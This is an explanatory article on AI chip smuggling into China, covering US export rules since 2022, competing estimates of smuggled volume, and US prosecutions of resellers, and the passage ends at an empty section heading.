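# AI Chip Smuggling into China: Its Scale, the Prosecutions, and Whether Enforcement Could Matter

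## What do US chip controls forbid, and what counts as smuggling?

AI chip smuggling means moving advanced processors, nearly all designed by Nvidia, into China without the licence that US law requires. The trade grew after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of such chips to slow China's development of AI for military and civilian use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Most known shipments went through companies in third countries, and prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought criminal cases over them. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times, so a shipment's legality depends on its date as well as on the chip, the buyer and the destination.

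### Chips, servers and a common unit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Nvidia has sold the A100, then the H100 and H200 (the "Hopper" generation), then the B200 and B300 ("Blackwell"). Buyers usually get the chips in servers, which are complete computers that can weigh more than 100 kilograms. A server usually holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, cooling and the fast links that let the eight work together. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell assemble the servers, so a smuggled chip has usually passed through at least one legitimate company besides Nvidia.

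Chip generations differ so much in speed that a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI converts counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), using the number of 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion such operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as about 0.315 H100e, and the 400 A100s in one American case count as about 126. Epoch AI's figures for newer chips imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so an eight-chip B200 server equals about 20 H100e and an eight-chip A100 server about 2.5.

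The unit measures only arithmetic performance. An H200 counts as 1, the same as an H100, although it has about three-quarters more memory, which helps in running large models.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first chip rule in October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, so the rule was in practice a ban. It applied to Nvidia's chips even though they are made in Taiwan, because under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

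The A100 and the H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, the same designs with slower links, and sold them to China legally for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, and the A800 and H800 came under the licence requirement too. The main remaining test is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800, and the A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. More important for smuggling cases, the same rule extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they buy. Selling an H100 to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company then required a licence, just as a sale to Shenzhen did.

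The legal force of that headquarters clause later became doubtful. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. This made it unclear whether the parts of the rule that restated older requirements still applied. A year later, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, the Commerce Department acknowledged that Chinese firms had for more than a year been able to buy high-end AI components without a licence. BIS closed the gap only in November 2026, with a rule that also restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

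Meanwhile, Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it slow enough to fall below the 2023 thresholds. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, and exports stopped. The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*). But by then Beijing had its own reasons to refuse the chip. It restricted imports, and legal sales did not recover.

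In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected Chinese customers, with the US Treasury to receive 25% of each sale. BIS wrote the decision into a rule in January 2026. Introl's *The H200 Paradox* summarises the change as a move from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with the 25% taken as a tariff under Section 232, a law on imports that affect national security. The 25% is charged as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur the tariff on arrival and undergo testing before going on to China. The rule also caps Chinese purchases of a product at half the volume that US customers buy. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify, and the ban on exporting them directly to China stayed in place.

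### What became of the H200 sales

In late February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

A shortage of licences does not explain the smuggling. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The companies had sought 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle.

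The obstacle was in Beijing. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, and the commission held the orders back. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described the quantity shipped as "trivial", as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported. The block loosened in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, describes deliveries of roughly 10,000 H200s to each of those two companies. Regulators still wanted most of each company's licensed allowance kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. (For US export control purposes Hong Kong is part of China, so moving the chips there changes nothing in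 American law.)

Sales then picked up briefly, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. At $25,000 a chip, the price that several of Epoch AI's H100 cases imply, that would be a little under 100,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number licensed. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included such sales. The shipments have stopped, although as of early December 2026 the United States is still willing to license H200 sales to China.

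The legal alternative to smuggled chips has therefore been small, late and short-lived. It also never included Blackwell chips, which *Financial Times* reporters found in 2025 were the ones grey-market buyers wanted most.

### Four ways to get computing power

A Chinese company that wants AI computing power can get it from four sources, and public argument often runs them together.

In a licensed sale, as under the H200 arrangement, BIS approves a named buyer and the chips enter China openly. Chips below the thresholds, as the H20 was before April 2025, need no licence and are also legal imports.

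Smuggling is the physical movement of controlled chips into China without the required licence. It nearly always begins with diversion, which means sending a product to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Diverted chips may never reach China, because customs officers may stop them or they may end up in a third country. Epoch AI therefore discounts the number of chips reported as diverted when estimating how many reached China.

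Remote access lets a Chinese company use chips that never enter China, for example by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia. Until November 2026 US rules generally allowed this if the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not prohibited. Epoch AI excludes remote access from its smuggling totals. A report that a Chinese laboratory trained a model on banned Blackwell chips is therefore not proof of smuggling, since the chips may have been legally in another country.

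Domestic chips are those designed by Chinese companies, above all Huawei's Ascend series. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary about the H200 decision, argued that Huawei's 910C depended on chips the company had procured illegally from Taiwan, and that Chinese factories could not yet match it at scale. The committee was making a case for strict controls, which is a reason for caution about its claims. If it is right, part of China's "domestic" supply also came from breaking export rules, though by a different route from the resale of Nvidia servers. The cases in Epoch AI's database all concern Nvidia chips.

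An invented example shows how the categories divide. In 2024 a Singapore company buys a hundred H100 servers and tells the seller that they will run in a data centre in Malaysia. No US licence is necessary, because the requirement at that date covers neither country. What happens next decides the legal position:

- The servers go to Malaysia, and a Chinese AI company rents them over the network. This is remote access, and in 2024 it is generally lawful.
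- The servers go to Malaysia, but the company that takes delivery is a subsidiary of the Chinese firm. The headquarters clause applies and the transfer needs a licence. Without one it is an export violation, although nobody has smuggled anything into China.
- Someone repacks the servers and ships them to Shenzhen. This is smuggling, even though the last leg runs from Malaysia to China and never touches American soil. US rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another.

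If the Singapore company planned the Shenzhen shipment from the start, its declaration to the seller was also false, and the company was a "pass-through", the investigators' term for a firm that buys as the declared user and sends the goods on to someone else. The invoice and the shipping papers for the first leg can look the same in all three versions, so telling the versions apart requires checking where the machines are and who uses them.

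Under the November 2026 rule, the first sale in the example would now need a licence unless the end user had its headquarters in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. Supplying a data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power would also need a licence. The rule also contains statements about whether earlier arrangements of that kind were legal, but the law firm calls those statements contestable.

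### The offences, and who enforces them

Under the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, anyone who wilfully exports or re-exports a controlled item without the required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. To prove wilfulness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is why they rely so heavily on private messages and false paperwork.

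Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and money laundering, which carries a maximum of 20. The American smuggling statute covers goods that leave the United States illegally, a narrower meaning than journalists give the word. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia to Shenzhen may fall outside that statute and still violate the Export Control Reform Act. The money laundering charge lets prosecutors go after the payments.

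BIS, the regulator, sets the thresholds, grants or refuses licences, and keeps the Entity List of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. It has its own investigators and can fine a company without a criminal trial, but it cannot bring criminal charges. The Justice Department brings them, and its prosecutors work with BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Singapore and Taiwan prosecute under their own laws.

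Epoch AI notes that buying or selling an export-controlled chip in China breaks no Chinese law. Dealers in this grey market can advertise, and buyers inside China have little to fear from the police. US enforcement therefore has to target sellers, brokers, freight companies and data centres outside China.

### Why a stolen model raises the question

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours. Once a foreign state has a copy, nobody can take it back. But using it on a large scale requires many of the chips that the controls cover, because every request takes up chip time. The state would have to get those chips from the same four sources. It might hesitate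 to load stolen weights into a rented data centre abroad, where the operator or another government could discover them or switch off the machines. That would leave the chips already in China, whether imported under licence, made there or smuggled in. Stronger enforcement against diversion can reduce only the smuggled part, mostly by stopping future shipments.

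## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It puts a 90% chance on the true number being between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Two earlier estimates have lower central figures and wider ranges. All three start from the smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have found, then scale it up to allow for what they have missed. Most of the uncertainty comes from that scaling, which is close to guesswork.

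### Multiplying dealers by sales

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, and plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). It also gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. The follow-up, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), put the 2024 figure at about 140,000, eleven times the earlier 12,500, with a 90% interval from about 20,000 to 800,000.

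Grunewald and Fist based their estimate on the number of dealers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 distributors advertising controlled chips online, and its reporters reached 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, roughly half to double the *Journal*'s count, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a distribution of possible totals.

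The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month per dealer. Multiplying them gives 75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year, which is close to their answer. The total is about 8,000 if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges and 1.8 million if both are at the top.

The rest comes from a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy directly from server makers and send part of the hardware on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the dealer route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

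The weak input is sales per dealer. The paper interprets press reports as showing that the average dealer sold about 200 controlled chips a year, and it uses that average as the bottom of its range. Seventy dealers selling 200 chips each would come to 14,000, a tenth of the published median. The paper goes higher because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so a few large dealers could account for most of the volume. That is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, and that the biggest operations may have gone unreported. The data don't show which effect is stronger.

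Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or roughly 98,000 chips. They call the data patchy and likely unreliable, so the total is only weak confirmation. Some listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same stock.

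### Extending the count through 2025

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that 452,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Zakaria started with the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s. He then added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from his own simulation. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because the article discusses the Supermicro charges, which became public in March 2026.

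Before the news of those charges, Zakaria's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025. He then raised his lower bound on smuggling to reflect the case, and the median rose by 30%. He warns that any new data point can change the estimate substantially.

The arithmetic has two problems, though neither invalidates the estimate. Epoch AI thinks about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s, which would make the 2024 figure 103,000 H100e and the two-year total about 415,000. The 90% interval, roughly 194,000 to 1.3 million, also comes from adding the two years' lower bounds together and their upper bounds together. Unless the errors in the two years move together, both years are unlikely to fall at the same extreme, so the true 90% interval would be narrower.

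The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a cross-check by Nick Corvino, who used the work that China's AI companies do to estimate the country's total computing power at 2.8 million H100e. That is almost exactly Zakaria's total from all sources. The match makes the total more credible but is very little help in checking the smuggling figure. If Zakaria's smuggling figure were double the true number, correcting it would lower his total by only 8%, far less than the error in either method.

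### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on chips resold inside China. The two estimates should in theory agree, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then reach a Chinese buyer.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed. The cases range from one involving a college student and six chips to the Supermicro case, which involved about 80,000. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

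To discount for unproven allegations and for chips that never arrived, Epoch AI multiplies by a reporting-accuracy factor with a median of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that ever comes to light, for which it uses a median of about 25%. With the medians alone, the sum is:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Yet Epoch AI's published median for this half of the model is about 530,000. Most of the gap comes from extra discounts on the two largest cases. For Supermicro, the simulation draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reaching China, while the database counts the full $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for in an audit, it draws between zero and 50,000 chips, while the database counts all 50,000.

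If both draws are at the midpoints of their ranges, the Supermicro figure falls from 141,000 H100e to 106,000 and the Megaspeed figure from 111,000 to about 55,000. The ten other cases add roughly 30,000. The starting figure is then 191,000 instead of 282,000, and the same multiplication and division give about 610,000. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the shapes of the distributions, which midpoints don't capture.

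Repeating the sum at other detection rates shows how much depends on that one number:

| Detection rate | Database at face value | With the two largest cases discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million H100e | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million. The right-hand column varies only the detection rate and covers almost the same range, so the other uncertainties matter much less.

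The table has a row for 60% because Epoch AI gives the detection rate a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The published lower end of 180,000 fits the wider interval better, though the other discounts could also have lowered it. The two intervals have nearly the same median, and the choice between them hardly affects the central estimate.

Epoch AI's resale estimate closely follows the CNAS dealer model. It keeps the range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters were counting. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which is twelve times the CNAS monthly range. For April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked Nvidia's H20, it allows for annual rates of up to 40,000 chips per dealer, because the *Financial Times* found one that sold almost $400 million worth in those months. It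 then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the average is higher than expected

Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of its two estimates (615,000, halfway between 530,000 and 700,000), even though it gives more weight to the lower one. This is because Epoch AI averages individual draws from the two simulations, and both have a long tail of very high totals.

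Averaging two estimates can give a higher median than either has alone. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging one independent draw from each gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 900,000. The median rises because five of the nine pairs include at least one draw of 1.5 million, which is enough to bring the average to 900,000 or more.

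Averaging raises the bottom of the interval in the same way, from 180,000 and 230,000 in the separate estimates to 290,000 in the combined one. Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. But if the diversion estimate has the lognormal shape that its median and interval suggest, that estimate alone implies about a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000. The extra confidence comes from averaging, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. A more cautious method would be to pick one of the two estimates at random in each run. This would put the lower end between 180,000 and 230,000, and the median between 530,000 and 700,000.

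### The detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled AI chips is detected. To estimate it, Epoch AI looked to detection rates for other hidden offences, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these offences more similar to chip diversion than drug smuggling is, because diversion involves financial fraud. It also argues that discovering past smuggling is easier than stopping it as it happens, since one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. This reasoning is reasonable, but the detection rate for tax evasion is weak evidence of how often smuggled servers are detected.

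The share of smuggled chips that has been uncovered may also differ from the share of cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the database (89%), so the share of chips uncovered depends mostly on whether investigators tend to find the largest schemes. If they do, 25% is too low an estimate, but it is too high if another operation as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme is still hidden.

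The figure is lower for recent shipments because smuggling takes time to become public. A chip that entered China in December 2025 had only four months to come to light before Epoch AI published, and in the Supermicro case the indictment came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer. Some cases may never become public. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that cases "died inside Commerce". A database of public allegations would miss any case that officials knew about and dropped.

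Dividing by a fixed detection rate also treats every discovery as a sign of more hidden chips, so each newly alleged H100e adds 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2, to the estimated total. But a large discovery could equally mean that investigators have found a good part of what was hidden, in which case the estimated total should stay the same and the detection rate should rise.

### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

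Epoch AI notes that its median lies well within the intervals of the other two estimates, and that their medians lie well within its own interval. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the intervals are so wide and the three estimates share much of their evidence.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Press counts of dealers; order sizes in press reports |
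| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS figure for 2024; the *Financial Times* finding; the Supermicro case |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | The CNAS dealer ranges; many of the same press reports; the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases |

All three estimates rely on the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of dealers, so if that count was misleading, all three are affected. Epoch AI's database also lists, as separate cases, the orders for 2,400 and 4,800 chips that Grunewald and Fist used to justify a high sales range. The two halves of Epoch AI's model overlap too, because five of the twelve diversion cases are also in its table of resale evidence. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell how many of the chips on sale in China in 2025 came through the alleged Supermicro scheme.

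The estimates differ more on the mix of chips than on their number. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. In H100 equivalents (H100e), its estimate triples from 159,000 to 480,000, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster. ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 chips for 2025 and assumes fewer were Blackwells.

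### Evidence from outside the models

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion in Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened export rules that spring. The report drew on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense.

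Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year would bring 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's median for 2025. The two are compatible because the newspaper's figure is a minimum. But the H20 ban gave buyers an unusually strong reason to turn to the grey market in those months, and the rest of the year may have been quieter. The finding is good evidence that smuggling could reach billions of dollars a year, but weaker evidence for the exact total, and Epoch AI had already used it to build the resale estimate.

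Customs records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on dealers or indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have less reason to hide the servers than Malaysian exporters do, because importing them doesn't break Chinese law.

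At the *Financial Times* ratio of dollars to chips, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 140,000 H100e through one country, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. Trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port or the two customs services classify them differently, and not every server contains controlled chips. The comparison also excludes chips that travelled through other countries. Even so, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a trade of only a few thousand chips a year.

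Individually documented transactions add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a report from a Washington research group that uses public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total and averaged $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

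Together those sums are about 1.5% of what the *Financial Times* found in a single quarter. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The university purchases are also weaker evidence of smuggling than they appear, because an A100 sold in Beijing in 2025 may be old stock bought legally. Examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute and a tender from a Shanghai university for two A800s. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and 121,000 A800s in the following year.

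The same doubt applies to part of a larger set of records. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement documents and traced a network of 374 companies that supplied A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips. Of these chips, only the H100 always needed a licence to be shipped to China, because it went on sale after the first controls. The records are better evidence of who wants the chips than of how many were smuggled.

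### What has come out since

No official estimate appears to be public. Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers in 2025 that smuggling was "a fact", but Quartz's report of his remarks gives no number. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how many of the company's chips had been diverted. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what the hearing left unanswered.

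Nvidia called the trade "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's figures fit that description in one sense, since 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, but it is a much larger share of China's.

Epoch AI has not published a revised total, but two later developments affect its inputs, one pointing to a lower total and the other to a higher one. The first is that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). US officials still suspect that some went to China, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right and the Megaspeed entry drops to zero, the discounted calculation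 at a 25% detection rate falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000.

The other is a much larger allegation. In November 2026 The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* described a network of companies around a Megaspeed executive that had arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, the network allegedly moved 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. That is more chips than Epoch AI's database contains. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) reported that Bloomberg separately found evidence of smuggling by Chinese companies linked to the same executive.

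It is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips physically entered China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), a second-hand account, describes a network that supplied chips to some customers and rented computing power to others, but does not establish how many chips crossed the border. Grunewald adds that the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unknown. Some shipments may also date from 2026, after the period the estimates cover.

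Adding the 240,000 to Epoch AI's model and dividing by the 25% detection rate would raise the total by more than 750,000 H100e, but that result depends far too heavily on a borrowed rate. It is safer to use the allegation only to test the bottom of the range. If all 240,000 chips reached China by the end of 2025, the known cases alone would come to about 300,000 H100e, with Supermicro at its midpoint, the usual 80% for accuracy, and Megaspeed left out to avoid double counting. That is already above the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, before any allowance for undetected smuggling. If only half of the chips arrived, the known cases would come to about 205,000, and the low end of the interval would still be possible.

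## How did the resellers prosecuted in the United States move chips, and what happened in court?

Four cases that US prosecutors have announced against resellers since August 2025 follow a similar pattern. A small company buys chips or servers and declares that it, or a plausible customer, will use them. The shipping papers give a false buyer, destination or description of the goods, and the shipment goes to China through a third country, usually Malaysia or Singapore.

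Each of these lies makes a licence look unnecessary. A sale from one American company to another is not an export. Until November 2026, most exports to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence either. In one Los Angeles case, the papers named those two countries and looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Labelling a board of AI chips an "adapter" removes any reason to ask about a licence.

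### ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with one count under the Export Control Reform Act over chips that their company, ALX Solutions, exported to China. The U.S. Department of Justice valued the chips at tens of millions of dollars. According to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, firms in Hong Kong and China paid ALX, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, while other companies received the shipments. Prosecutors also say that agents found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the rules. It is unclear whether either defendant has entered a plea.

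The Florida case, from November 2025, concerns Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors say never completed a property deal. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) names Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li as the people who ran it and reports that it received $3.89 million from China. Janford allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

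If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, the two shipments that agents stopped totaled 130 H100e of computing power, slightly more than the 126 H100e in the A100s that had already left.

The charges are broader than in the ALX case. Another defendant, Jing Chen, who was in the country on a student visa, is charged with smuggling and money laundering conspiracy as well as export violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The status of this case is also unclear.

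### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Houston on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The plea stayed secret until 8 December, when prosecutors announced a wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, and charges against two more men. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, called the prosecution a "purported first-of-its-kind case".

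Much of the $160 million was only an agreement to buy, and the amount that certainly reached China is far smaller. In March 2026 the news magazine The Wire China reported, drawing on Hsu's plea agreement, that he had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for that total. The first lot was 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

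Hsu next ordered 300 boards, with 2,400 chips, for $55.6 million. The customer this time was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu told Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use the chips. When he tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February 2025, BIS agents detained them. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part.

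The two orders total $66 million. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, gives a similar figure, putting Hsu's purchases from his supplier at $60 million or more. So well over half of the headline sum may not represent actual purchases. Chips worth at least $10.8 million reached China, but the full amount is uncertain because Hsu kept buying after the Atlanta seizure and began sending chips through warehouses around New York.

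Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly arranged for goods to be disguised there. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by another BIS agent, O'Neill (2025) says Gong hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a brand that does not seem to exist. Gong gave instructions in a group chat whose title translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 a member of the chat reported finishing 60 units. O'Neill takes these to be baseboards, which could have held 480 chips in total. Export declarations from the shipping company that handled these goods listed "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto.

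In May agents learned that more pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin went there on 12 May and watched two men changing labels. One told him it was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods the next day, and the buyers, who thought the undercover agent had stolen them, offered him $1 million to give them back.

The buyers wanted to inspect the goods before paying. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, supplied six inspectors. On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes while undercover agents watched, and the buyers wired $1 million to a bank account that the US government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, but more BIS agents also arrived and detained everything.

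The load was worth about $30.3 million and included 91 eight-chip H200 boards, or 728 chips, along with older A100 boards and servers. Some of the paperwork pointed to a retailer in Massachusetts, so the network seems to have had suppliers besides Hsu. In June agents also detained 85 A100s, worth $663,000, that had been stored at Yuan's company and were booked on a flight to Taiwan.

The U.S. Department of Justice says the operation seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s, the $1 million payment and the Atlanta boards, valued at what Hsu paid for them, total about $38 million, so agents must have made other seizures. In one, they took equipment addressed to an air freight facility in Mississauga, Ontario, according to *Canadian businessman called national security danger* (Humphreys, 2025).

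### Greg Lui and Earthmade Computer

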